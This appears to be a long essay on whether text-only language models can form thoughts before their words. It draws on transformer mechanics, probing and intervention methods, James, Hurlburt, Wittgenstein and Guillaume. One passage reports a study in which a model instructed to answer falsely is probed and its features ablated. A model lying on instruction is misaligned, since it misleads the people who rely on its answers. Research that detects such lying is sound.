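# Whether a language model trained only on text can think before or apart from that text

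## What it would mean to think before or apart from text

People often reject a word because it is not what they meant. A woman describing her brother to a friend calls him stubborn, takes it back, tries loyal, rejects that too, and settles on steadfast. She judged the first two words against some standard, and it can't have been the word steadfast, because she had not found it yet. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have long disagreed about what that standard is and whether it could exist in a mind without words. In recent years the same question has come up about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which compute text one small piece at a time after training on enormous amounts of writing. Whether a system trained only on text can have anything like the woman's sense of what she meant depends a good deal on what "thought" and "text" mean.

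There is no agreed definition of thought, and a strict one would settle the dispute in advance. If a thought is defined as a silent sentence, nobody has ever had one without words, and if only a creature with a body can have thoughts, no program has them. A looser definition that leaves both questions open is that a thought is a state that is about something, can match or fail to match it, and affects what its owner says or does next. Concepts are the reusable parts of such thoughts. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes them as internal models of categories, situations and events, and of one's own inner state. In a similarly loose sense, a person understands a word when she can use it, recognise a paraphrase of it and notice where it does not fit.

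Mitchell and Krakauer concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition, and that researchers still disagree about how far concepts are innate, depend on the body or require language. They also report a 2022 survey that asked 480 natural-language processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the split is little evidence of how the respondents rated any model of that year.

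Whether a model is conscious is a separate question. The woman experiences her dissatisfaction with "stubborn", and that experience may be how she knows the word is wrong. But a state can be about something and affect later behaviour whether or not anyone experiences it, so evidence that a model has such states doesn't show whether it is conscious.

"Text" is also ambiguous. It can mean the words a model is about to write or the texts its developers trained it on. A student may know exactly what she will write in an exam before she picks up the pen, and have learned all of it from the textbook. Knowing her answer in advance doesn't show that she can do more than repeat what she has read.

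### Four relations between thought and text

A thought could come before either of these texts, or stand apart from either, which gives four relations to keep separate.

*Temporal priority* means that a thinker forms a thought before the words that express it. For example, a person in a meeting can know that they are going to object, and to what, before they have a sentence ready. The psychologist William James called this state an anticipatory intention. A language model asked to explain whether a contract is valid would show temporal priority if its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes before each piece of text, already determined the verdict while it was producing the opening words of the explanation.

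*Developmental priority* means that a thinker has concepts before it learns any language. A baby of a few months who expects a toy hidden behind a screen to still be there would be an example, if that is the right reading of her behaviour. A machine example would be a robot controller trained first on camera images and movement, and only later on text. A model trained only on text can hardly qualify, because its parameters are random when training starts and everything it learns after that comes from language.

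*Independence of wording* means that a thought's content is held in a form not tied to one phrasing or language. Bilingual people sometimes remember what a friend told them but not which language she used. A model would have something comparable if the same pattern in its internal states represented both an English sentence and its French translation, and guided what the model wrote next in either language.

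*Independence of the training text* means that a thought's content does not derive wholly from the texts the thinker learned from. A cook knows the taste of burnt garlic from having burnt some. Similarly, a model that learned what turquoise looks like from photographs would know something it had not learned from text. This independence is hard for a text-only model to achieve, and also hard to define. Producing a new sentence is not enough, since a program can do that by reordering old material. A correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is a harder case, because the proof appears in no text, although all of its premises may. This difficulty reflects an older dispute over whether symbols alone can ever give access to the things they are about.

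A system can have some of these relations and lack others. An actor knows her next line before she speaks it, but only in one wording, so she has temporal priority without independence of wording. A historian who knows the Roman Senate only from texts can still plan a lecture on it and give the lecture in three languages. A text-only model might likewise have temporal priority and independence of wording but no source other than text. A model trained on photographs, by contrast, might get its concept of turquoise from pictures and still plan no further than the next word it writes.

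### How a language model produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail. Given the fragment "The kettle is on the", the program first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads or produces as single units. In this example, we assume each word is one token. For each token, the program looks up a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training. The vector it looks up for "the" is the same in every sentence. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

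The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Write $h_l$ for the internal state at one token position after layer $l$. Each layer adds two updates to what was there:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

The attention update combines information from the internal states at the current position and all earlier ones, weighting some more than others. The feed-forward update uses only the state at the current position. So the state at "kettle" can include information from "The" and "kettle", but not from later tokens. The state at the final "the" can include information from all five tokens. It starts as a vector for only the word "the", but as it passes through the layers it can come to carry information about a kettle and the sort of thing a kettle stands on.

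After the last layer the program multiplies the final state $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. (Models also rescale $h$ just before this step, as the equations in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) show; the rescaling does not matter here.) The product $Wh$ is a list of scores $z$, one per token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

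$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 4 for "stove", 3 for "table" and 1 for "moon". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. The program either takes the most likely token or draws one at random with these probabilities. Say it picks "stove".

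The model then appends "stove" to the fragment and repeats the whole computation for the new position. The new token enters at the bottom of the stack as a vector. The internal states at the five earlier positions also remain available, because attention can read them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) is one of many papers that give the rule for this. The model's next step can therefore draw on its earlier internal states as well as the text.

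In Ferrando and colleagues' account, however, attention in layer $l$ reads what the earlier positions held after layer $l-1$, so information that travels between positions can only move up the stack. What the top layer computed at "the" can reach the next position only through the choice of "stove". The program could also discard the earlier states and recompute them from the same tokens and weights (the numbers set in training), so the states are not a private record. They may still hold more than the words express, possibly including something about words still to come.

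A model of this kind also can't do quite what the woman did with "stubborn". *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists the inability to modify text already produced among the effects that this way of generating text has on a model. Once the model has written "stubborn", it can add "or rather, steadfast", but it can't take the first word back. To reject a word without leaving a trace in the text, it would have to do so inside its layers, before the program picks a token.

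### Training on text and on other things

A model's weights are set in training. In pretraining, the longest phase, the program takes a real text, computes probabilities for each next token, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. For each token, the quantity to reduce is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. McCoy and colleagues argue that language models have adapted to solve the problem of predicting the next word in Internet text, including computer code, and that the models' habits are easiest to understand with that problem in mind.

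Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also score its answers, using people's judgements or automatic checks such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model can go through all of this with text as its only input. But the scores can add information that may not appear in any document, such as a person's preference or a fact about how some code ran. A model with text-only pretraining and no further training is therefore the clearest case for studying whether a model can think independently of its training text.

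Writing in 2023 about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues set later training aside because they conjectured that the much longer prediction phase does more to shape a model's basic nature. That conjecture may hold less well today. In announcing *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI lists reinforcement learning alongside pretraining as part of how the model was made.

Training on images gives a model a source of information about the world other than what people have written, and today's leading systems have had it. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely used index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic states that it trains its Claude models on text, images and multimedia, and its *Model Training Notice* also describes a reinforcement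 learning stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video in pretraining, followed by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and training on human-preference data. That card covers an earlier generation than Gemini 4, but Google is unlikely to have since returned to training on text alone.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Part of the audio and video went in as transcripts or captions, so some of the multimodal training data was text. OpenAI applies these disclosures to later releases in the model's lifecycle, which seem to include GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

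Claude and GPT-6 were trained on images as well as text, so an ability in either model is not by itself evidence of what text alone makes possible. Researchers need either models trained only on text, many of which are older or smaller, or a reason to think that the images made no difference to the ability.

### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a model has settled something before writing it, researchers examine the internal states. One method is to fit a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a property off an internal state:

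$$y = Ah + b$$

In the contract example, a researcher would run the model on a thousand questions, save $h$ at some layer at the first word of each explanation, and label each saved state with the verdict the model eventually gave. She would then choose $A$ and $b$ so that $y$ is positive for "valid" and negative for "invalid", and test the probe on questions she had kept back. If it predicts those verdicts well, the verdict is recoverable from the state at that early point.

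A probe's high accuracy can be misleading, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews ways to check it. One is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Another check is to train a probe on the states of a network with randomised weights, which can contain a surprising amount of decodable information. Linear probes, like the one above, tend to be more selective than more complex ones.

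A harder problem, even after all these checks, is that the researcher adds the probe from outside and the model may not use what it finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a certain linguistic property did not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. With the contracts, the early state might carry only the word "unsigned" from the question, and a probe could predict "invalid" from that even if the model had not settled on an answer.

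An intervention changes the state and observes the result:

$$h' = h + cv$$

Here $v$ is a direction, a list of numbers as long as $h$, and $c$ sets how far to push and which way. The direction often comes from a probe's weights, or from subtracting the average state for one answer from the average for another. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h'$, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with what the model would have written otherwise. The input and the weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from the change. Instead of adding a direction, she can also copy part of a computation from a run on one input into a run on another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the output of a feed-forward block, which changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France" when copied into the second run. Neuroscientists also combine decoding with causal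 manipulation, but *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that their manipulations are usually less precise than those possible in an artificial network.

If changing the model's internal state at the first word of an explanation switched the whole explanation from "valid" to "invalid", that early state would be among the causes of the later words. Thinking before the text in time requires at least this causal link, which no probe can establish.

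Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* how much the results of the two methods can differ. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a text-only model from Google with later instruction tuning, to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. They took an existing probe for truth and broke the model's internal states down into features, which are recurring directions that a second network picks out. Then they ranked the features twice, by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing sixteen features that mattered only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

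The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The result also comes from one preprint about one task. Of the 90 answers that changed in a set of 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of the correct answer. The features clearly affected the output, but removing them did not make the model honest.

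In general, interventions show that a change mattered, but it takes more work to show that the change was the one intended. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that an edit can leave some of the targeted information in place, or damage other properties that happen to go with it. A large value of $c$ can also push the state outside the range the model produces by itself, and then the effect may reveal little about how the model ordinarily works. Both methods also examine a finished model as it writes. Developmental priority and independence of the training text require a different kind of evidence, because they concern the order in which the model acquired the content of its states during training, and where that content came from.

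## What James found by introspection about the intention to speak

Psychologists in the 1880s had to study thoughts by having them and trying to notice what they were like, whereas researchers today can save a language model's internal states and change them. William James thought his colleagues did this kind of introspection badly. In January 1884 he published "On Some Omissions of Introspective Psychology" in *Mind* to show how much of inner life they had overlooked. He reused much of it in the chapter on the stream of thought in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

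The psychologists James argued against held that a mind contains only definite images, such as the look of a table or the sound of the word "table", and that thinking is one image after another. On that view, someone still looking for a word has nothing in mind where the word will go. James compared these psychologists to people who describe a river as pails and barrels of water and forget the water that flows between them.

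### The intention and the words

Suppose a guest at dinner is about to warn his host that a candle is too close to the curtain. Before he has said any of it, even silently, he already intends to say exactly that. James calls such an intention "an absolutely distinct state of consciousness". If the guest examines it, he finds hardly any images, either of words or of things. If he waits, words come to him and replace the intention, but he accepts the ones that agree with it and rejects the ones that don't, so it must have been something in its own right. He can only call it "the intention to say that the candle is too close to the curtain", using words he had not yet found when he had it. James guesses that a good third of mental life consists of rapid anticipations like this one.

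If the intention disappears when the words arrive, the speaker can hardly use it to reject them. James's answer is in his analysis of what passes through someone's mind while saying "the pack of cards is on the table". He holds that the speaker has the whole thought throughout, rather than one part for the pack and then another for the table. Just before speaking, the speaker has it as an intention to utter that sentence. At "cards" the cards are most prominent in the thought, and at "table" the table is. So only the wordless form of the intention goes at the first word. The content remains as what James calls a fringe, a faint awareness of how each word relates to the rest, and the speaker can still notice when a word doesn't fit.

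James was arguing against a French writer, Egger, who held that the idea of a sentence comes before or after the words, never alongside them. James thought the idea was usually present throughout the sentence. But he agreed with Egger that people know better what they meant once they have said it, so he drew his diagram of the thought higher at the end of the sentence than at the beginning.

James's best-known supporting case is the forgotten name. He says that a man trying to recall the name Spalding is in a different state from when he is trying to recall Bowles, although neither name is in his mind. The man may have the rhythm of the name or a hint of its first letter, and if a friend suggests the wrong name he rejects it at once. James considers the objection that only the effort to recall the name remains, and one effort is much like another, so the man must be reading the difference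 back into the experience from names he found later. He replies that feeling an absence is not the same as feeling nothing, and that two feelings can differ even when we have no word for the difference.

That answers anyone who thinks the difference is impossible, but it offers only James's own impression as evidence that the difference exists. The instant rejection of wrong names is better evidence, because the friend can observe it too. But the man is trying to recall a particular name he already knows, and he may be comparing each suggestion with a half-recalled version of it. The woman who chose "steadfast" to describe her brother wasn't looking for a particular word, and "constant" might have satisfied her just as well. Her case is therefore better evidence than his that a thought can exist without being tied to one wording.

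James also describes someone reading aloud from a book he has never seen. The reader stresses nearly every word correctly, and James argues that he could not do this without some sense of the rest of the sentence. After "no more" he expects a "than", and after an opening "however" he expects a "yet" or a "still". This seems right, but James adds that a reader who understands almost none of the book's ideas can do it too. Such a reader is anticipating the grammar of someone else's sentence, and his eyes have probably run a few words ahead of his voice. The example shows that people can predict the form of what is coming, which language models also learn to do in training, but it doesn't show that a thought comes before its words.

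James also mentions slips in which a speaker says a sound or a whole word too early. He uses them to show that the brain begins preparing later words in advance. Anyone can record these slips without relying on introspection, but the thing that comes early is a word, so a person who planned everything in words from the start could make many of them too.

James considers whether a thought is tied to its wording. He points out that people can rarely repeat their exact words a moment after speaking, though they can easily put the same thing differently. He also imagines several thinkers who start from the same experience and reach the same practical conclusion, one in English words, another in German, and others through pictures or sensations of touch. He counts them all as having had substantially the same thought. Anyone can check the claim about memory, but whether the imagined thinkers had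 the same thought depends on how one counts thoughts, since people who agree only in their conclusion may have reached it by very different reasoning.

James knew a rival could argue that, in all his cases, one definite image calls up the next so quickly that people later believe, wrongly, that they felt it coming. He answered mostly with more examples. He also granted that a feeling of direction is lost as soon as anyone tries to hold on to it, which makes it very hard to study by introspection. And he gave evidence that words can seem to fit when they don't. He quoted a newspaper line about birds whose morning song made the air "moist, cool, and pleasant", and supposed that a hurried reporter had written it, and many readers had read it, without noticing that it makes no sense. The reporter presumably felt that his words fitted what he meant. So a speaker's sense of having found the right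 words doesn't prove that he had a definite thought for them to match.

### Imageless thought in the laboratory

In the first decade of the twentieth century, psychologists at Würzburg ran experiments to find out whether people think without images. In Karl Bühler's studies, the experimenter gave a trained observer a hard question or an aphorism. The observer said whether he agreed or understood, then described everything that had gone through his mind before he answered. Observers often reported that they had grasped the point without any word or picture in mind. The Würzburg psychologists concluded that thoughts are elements of the mind alongside sensations and images. At Cornell, Edward Titchener and his students repeated this kind of introspection and disagreed. They said that observers with enough training could always find at least a faint image if they looked hard enough.

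By 1911, according to the Chicago psychologist James Rowland Angell, the argument had become largely a matter of "It is!" or "It isn't!". In *Imageless Thought*, Angell tried to find what the two sides disagreed about. He noted that almost nobody denied that understanding something involves more than having an image of it. The British psychologist G. F. Stout, whom others often cited as a champion of imageless thought, had written that an idea can no more exist without an image than perception can without sensation. Stout meant only that the image is a less important part of the idea than its meaning. The two sides disagreed about whether there are whole moments of thought with no image or sensation in them. The American psychologist Robert Woodworth said there were, and that they were among the clearest moments people have.

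Angell sided with Titchener, but he could offer only explanations of why competent observers disagreed. Some people might have a kind of thought that others lacked, though he thought it more likely that one side was introspecting badly. He also listed ways sincere reports could mislead. A familiar line of reasoning might once have involved images and lost them through habit. The brain might reason unconsciously, leaving the person aware only of the result. Or the supposedly pure thought might be a bodily attitude so habitual that the person no longer noticed its sensations.

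None of these could be tested at the time. Each laboratory relied on observers it had trained itself and could check a report only by asking for another. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, point out that it is also very hard to tell an extremely faint image from no image at all. They cite a 1993 review by Monson and Hurlburt, which concluded that observers in the two laboratories had mostly described the same experience and that the psychologists had interpreted it differently. If so, the reports are more reliable than the dispute's reputation suggests, but they don't show which interpretation is right.

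Titchener's faint images are less of a problem for James than they were for Woodworth, because James wrote that the intention to speak contains hardly any images, not that it contains none. They would count against him only if they distinguished one intention from another. The dinner guest could not tell from a dim picture of a flame whether he was about to warn his host about the candle or admire it.

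### Random moments of ordinary life

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, collected reports in a different way, which he called Descriptive Experience Sampling. A person carries a beeper that goes off at random times. At each beep she writes down what she was experiencing just before it, and within 24 hours an interviewer questions her closely about that day's moments, usually six. They repeat this over several more days. The first days serve partly as training, because people are poor at describing a single moment until they have practised. Because the person can't predict the beeps and isn't doing a thinking task, the method is closer to ordinary life than the Würzburg experiments were.

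In *The phenomena of inner experience* (2008), the psychologists Heavey and Hurlburt sampled ten moments from each of 30 students, whom they chose from large introductory classes to cover different levels of psychological distress. In 22% of the moments, students reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought experienced without words, images or other symbols. They reported inner speech in 26%. Students differed widely, with one reporting unsymbolized thinking in 80% of moments and 8 of the 30 never reporting it.

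Hurlburt and Akhter describe Abigail, who was wondering at the beep whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She was sure that she was wondering about those two vehicles that afternoon, and that no words or pictures had gone with the thought. Another woman, Evelyn, was watching a commercial for an internet provider and wondering whether it was cheaper than her own. In the interview she phrased this thought in four different ways that all meant the same thing. By contrast, people who report inner speech soon become confident about the exact words.

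Evelyn's changing phrases could also come from forgetting, since James had noticed how fast people lose the words they have just used. But Frankfort (2024) points out in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought* that the participants who reported unsymbolized thinking also reported words or images at other beeps. They could tell thinking with words or images from thinking without them, at least on those occasions. Hurlburt's colleagues have also found fewer inner words during reading than people expect. In *Pristine Inner Experience While Silent Reading*, Brouwers, Heavey and colleagues (2018) sampled 16 students reading stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway, and found that an inner voice narrated the text in only about 3% of the sampled moments.

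In 1996, the philosopher Peter Carruthers had objected to Hurlburt's earlier reports. He pointed to experiments in which people choose an item because it is on the right of the display, then sincerely explain that they chose it for its better quality. Perhaps Hurlburt's participants do something similar. One of them, Diane, was looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket when the beep sounded. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, given its cost and how seldom she ate breakfast. Anyone who knew these things about Diane could have guessed that she was thinking this. Carruthers suggested that she had guessed it too, very fast, and mistaken the guess for an observation.

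Hurlburt and Akhter reply that the same argument would also rule out inner speech, which Carruthers accepts. They add that many participants believe thinking without words is impossible and are embarrassed to report it. People inventing a plausible account of their own minds would be unlikely to choose one they thought impossible. This reply works well for those participants, but it is weaker for people who report wordless thinking only after several interviews with psychologists who expect it. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that interviewers could lead people in this way and ask for studies by unconnected groups. In a later reply to Carruthers, *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading* (2009), Hurlburt grants that the sampling gives some support to the idea that people know their own attitudes by interpretation.

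Another critic, Persaud, asked whether people in these moments know only what they are thinking about, and not what they are thinking. In reply, *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) returns to Abigail, who was wondering whether Julio would come in a particular truck or in his car, not just thinking about the truck. A report that specific, if accurate, describes a whole thought.

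Even if Abigail's report is accurate, it supports only part of what James said. Hurlburt and Akhter insist that unsymbolized thinking is complete in itself and isn't the first stage of a sentence. Abigail was not about to say anything, so her report can't show whether a wordless thought governs the words that follow it. Hurlburt and Akhter also take no position on what processes underlie the experience, and Abigail's brain could have been processing words without her noticing.

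### Whether the thought was finished before the words

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who read James closely, thought James had misdescribed these cases. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he considers someone who is interrupted mid-sentence and later says, "I was going to say ...". James would explain this by a state that already held the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Wittgenstein compares it to continuing a line of thought from brief notes. The speaker remembers a few details of the situation and knows how to go on, though the details don't add up to the intention. Similarly, Wittgenstein thinks that saying a word is on the tip of one's tongue is more like saying "Now I know how to go on!" than like reporting an odd experience.

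Wittgenstein's objection is a strong reason not to use the experience as evidence, because nothing the speaker can recall of the moment contains the rest of the sentence. It is a much weaker reason to think that nothing was settled before the interruption. If the speaker could have gone on, and would have rejected most other endings, some state of him must account for that, whether or not he could find it by introspection. The objection shifts the question from what the intention feels like to what the speaker can do.

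The philosopher Frankfort makes a different objection, about thinking in inner speech. He draws on speech act theory, which distinguishes a remark's content from its force. A speaker can use "You're leaving" to state a fact, ask a question or give an order, and the content is the same each time. Frankfort argues that content and force come together only when a speaker produces a sentence, aloud or silently. What we ordinarily call someone's thought includes both, so on his account the thought cannot be complete before she produces the sentence. He holds that she has some information and a guiding intention beforehand, but that the thought itself is the act of producing the sentence.

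Abigail's wondering looks like a counterexample, and Frankfort answers it with a proposal by Vicente and Jorba. To say a sentence silently, a person works out its meaning and grammar, then its sounds, then the mouth movements that would produce them. The person checks each stage, and the check on meaning seems to happen before there is any sound to check. Someone who stops right after that check will be aware of what they were going to say without hearing any inner words. Unsymbolized thinking would then be inner speech abandoned early. This fits the reports but hasn't been shown to be true, and Vicente and Martínez-Manrique say in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking* that the phenomenon still hasn't been studied enough.

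Frankfort's argument is weak where it claims that force arrives only with the sentence, because people can know that they are going to ask or refuse something before they have any of the words. He also still allows for a guiding intention, which already counts as a thought under the loose definition adopted at the start. His real disagreement with James is about how complete that intention is, and James had conceded that it is fuller at the end of the sentence. The woman describing her brother needed only a thought definite enough to rule out "stubborn", and she may not have settled the rest until she hit on "steadfast".

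There is a reasonable case that, in people who can already speak, the intention to say something comes before the words. The case rests more on behavior others can observe, such as a speaker rejecting and replacing words or rephrasing the same message, than on how the intention feels.

### Ballard's childhood

All these people had learned a language long before anyone studied them. James's only witness on whether a child could think without one was a Mr Ballard, who taught at the National College in Washington and had been deaf since infancy. Ballard recalled riding through the country with his father when he was about eight, two or three years before he began to learn written language, and starting to ask himself how the world came into being. He wondered whether the first man could have risen out of an old tree stump, but dismissed the idea because the stump was the remains of a tree that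 must itself have grown from somewhere. James took this to show that thought without language is "perfectly possible".

In section 342 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says one would like to ask Ballard whether he is sure that this is the correct translation of his wordless thoughts into words. His difficulty is that nobody knows what would count as a correct translation here, or what such memories show about the boy on those rides. Someone who translates a French letter can compare the two texts, but Ballard had nothing from his childhood to compare with his English. Wittgenstein doesn't accuse him of lying, or even of misremembering.

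The passages James quotes don't record any behaviour that could serve as a check on Ballard's recollections, such as pointing at the stump and then at a man, or refusing an explanation that his brothers offered in gestures. They do say that he and his family communicated by natural signs or pantomime, and that his mother once told him, pointing at the sky, about a being up above. So he could communicate, though he had no written or spoken language. His recollections suggest that a child can be curious about origins before learning English, but a single memory written down in adulthood can't support much more than that.

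James's other cases don't help answer this question. A fluent speaker who forms a thought before its words may be using concepts that she learned through language years earlier. Wittgenstein similarly argues that nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist, and that a speaker can plan a sentence in advance because she already speaks the language. Someone can accept all of James's account of the moment before speaking and still hold that a child without language has no concepts.

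### What a machine state would have to do

We can't show that a text-only model meets James's description in full, because nobody knows how to check whether it feels anything. But much of the description concerns what the intention does, and we can restate that part as conditions for an internal state to meet. The model that has to explain whether a contract is valid can again serve as an example.

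The model's state before the explanation would need definite content, differing depending on whether the model was going to call the contract valid or void and staying much the same when someone rephrased the question. It would also have to leave the wording open, so a model with the verdict "void" in place should still be able to say "unenforceable" or "not binding", or write a sentence in French. If the state held only the word "void", ready for use four tokens later, the model would have chosen a word early, which is closer to the slips of the tongue James discussed than to the intention to speak. James allowed the intention a few images, so a trace of particular words in the state would not disqualify it.

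The state would also have to control the coming words. Let $x$ be the text so far and $w$ a word that suits verdict $A$ but not verdict $B$. With the text held fixed, a change from state $s_A$ to state $s_B$ should make that word less likely:

$$p(w \mid x, s_A) > p(w \mid x, s_B)$$

This should hold for many words that suit $A$, including ones the model would not otherwise have used. Researchers have intervened in roughly this way on models about to write.

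Rejection of wrong words is harder to establish, because every language model gives a low probability to words that fit badly with the text before them. A researcher could test for it by forcing a word on the model that conflicts with its verdict. Suppose the model has settled on "valid" and she makes the text read "The contract is not". A model that only continues from the words would probably write "valid" next and reverse the verdict. A model guided by its earlier state would keep the verdict, for example by writing "void". But that result would not show that the state was responsible, since the model can still read the question and might work out the verdict again. The researcher would also have to change the state to "invalid", leave the text alone, and see whether the model now continued with "valid". If it did, the state would be playing the same role as the woman's unspoken meaning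 when she rejected "stubborn".

Even if a state met all these conditions, the tests would not show whether it had what James cared about most, the speaker's feeling of where a thought is going. He was arguing against psychologists who accepted that thoughts tend in some direction but believed that only an outside observer could detect this. The conditions above describe such a tendency from the outside. A model's statement that it felt an intention before speaking would add little evidence, because the model learned to write from people who describe such feelings.

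## What Guillaume inferred from grammar about thought and language

James described what a speaker can notice just before speaking. The French linguist Gustave Guillaume (1883–1960) thought that speakers notice very little of what happens then, and that a linguist can learn more about it from their grammar than from their reports. As a young man he taught French to Russian emigrants, whose own language has no articles. Such pupils have to learn that *la girafe* sometimes means one animal and sometimes the whole species. Hirtle (1984), in *Gustave Guillaume 1883–1960*, suggests that teaching led Guillaume to ask how one grammatical form can have so many senses, the problem he studied for his first ten years of research.

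Guillaume collected as many real uses of a form as he could, then reasoned back to the mental operation that must have produced them. He believed that this operation was largely unconscious, so nobody could observe it directly, but that careful analysis could recover it. His 1919 book on the French article sorts many examples by shade of meaning, but he didn't find an operation that accounted for them until 1941.

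### From tongue to discourse

Guillaume distinguished tongue from discourse. Tongue (*langue*) is the permanent system of potential meanings and forms that a speaker has even when she is silent. Discourse is what she says on a given occasion. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had already separated *langue* from *parole*, or speech, in lectures he gave between 1907 and 1911, but Guillaume thought Saussure had left out time. In a 1948 lecture, Guillaume described language as a passage from tongue, which is always present in the speaker, to discourse, which is present only at moments. Toutain (2020) analyses this lecture closely in *Langue, parole et discours*.

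Sasseville (2013), in *Psychomécanique du langage et philosophie pour les enfants*, details Guillaume's contrast between tongue and discourse. A tongue takes centuries to build and is ready for speakers to use, but they have to build their discourse as they speak. Tongue divides up everything its speakers could think, while discourse expresses what one of them has just thought. Tongue has a limited stock of forms, from which speakers can produce an unlimited variety of discourse. Guillaume argued that nobody could speak without such a stock, because they would have to invent their means of expression as they needed them.

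Each form in tongue has a single potential meaning, which becomes one of several actual meanings when a speaker uses the form in discourse. Monneret (2018) explains in *Le problème de la représentation et sa solution dans la linguistique* that, for Guillaume, a potential meaning is always a movement of thought. The actual meaning depends on where the speaker stops that movement.

A movement takes time, and Guillaume called this very short time "operative time". He arrived at the idea in 1927 while thinking about French verbs. A French speaker uses the subjunctive for an event she treats as possible, as in *qu'il vienne*, "that he may come", and the indicative for one she treats as real, as in *il vient*, "he is coming". Something has to be possible before it can be actual, so Guillaume concluded that the mind must form the subjunctive before the indicative. The only place he could find for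 this order was the very short time in which a speaker puts a verb together. He used to say, "It takes time to think, as it takes time to walk." In *Temps et verbe* (1929) he treated all the French moods as stops along one operation. A speaker who stops it early gets an infinitive or a participle, in which time has no divisions. If she goes further she gets the subjunctive, and if she completes it she gets the indicative, with its past, present and future.

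The step from "possible before actual" to "subjunctive before indicative" is weak. The order in which things can happen isn't always the order in which people think of them. A couple have to meet before they can marry, but a person can think "married" without first thinking "met". Guillaume had no measure of the mental process itself, so he couldn't show that the subjunctive comes earlier in a speaker's mind.

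### The two French articles

Guillaume's account of the articles is the clearest example of his method. Sasseville illustrates it with four sentences about a giraffe:

| Sentence | Movement of thought | Where the speaker stops it | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Une girafe est un mammifère* (a giraffe is a mammal) | universal to singular | near the start | any giraffe |
| *Une girafe traverse le zoo* (a giraffe is crossing the zoo) | universal to singular | near the end | one giraffe, new to the listener |
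| *La girafe traverse le zoo* (the giraffe is crossing the zoo) | singular to universal | near the start | one giraffe, already known |
| *La girafe est un mammifère* (the giraffe is a mammal) | singular to universal | near the end | giraffes as a species |

The definition of a giraffe is the same in all four sentences, and so is the set of animals the word could apply to. Logicians call these the concept's comprehension and its extension. The sentences differ in how much of that set the speaker has in view, which Guillaume called *extensity*. Both articles can express the widest and the narrowest extensity, so *un* can't simply mean "one", and *le* can't simply mean "the one we know about".

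Suppose a visitor to the zoo is about to speak. In her tongue, *girafe* has no particular extensity, and she has to give it one. If she uses *un* (*une* before a feminine noun), her thought starts from giraffes in general and narrows towards a single giraffe. If she stops it almost at once, she means any giraffe, and can say that a giraffe is a mammal. If she lets it run to the end, she is left with one animal, and can say that a giraffe is crossing the zoo. The movement behind *le* (here *la*) follows the other in operative time. It begins with a single giraffe and widens to the species, and she can again stop it at either end. With $U$ for the universal and $S$ for the singular, Guillaume's diagram amounts to this:

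$$U_1 \xrightarrow{\ \text{un}\ } S_1 \qquad S_2 \xrightarrow{\ \text{le}\ } U_2$$

She can also stop at any point in between. A keeper who says "a giraffe eats less in winter", meaning any of the dozen in his care, has stopped partway through the narrowing movement.

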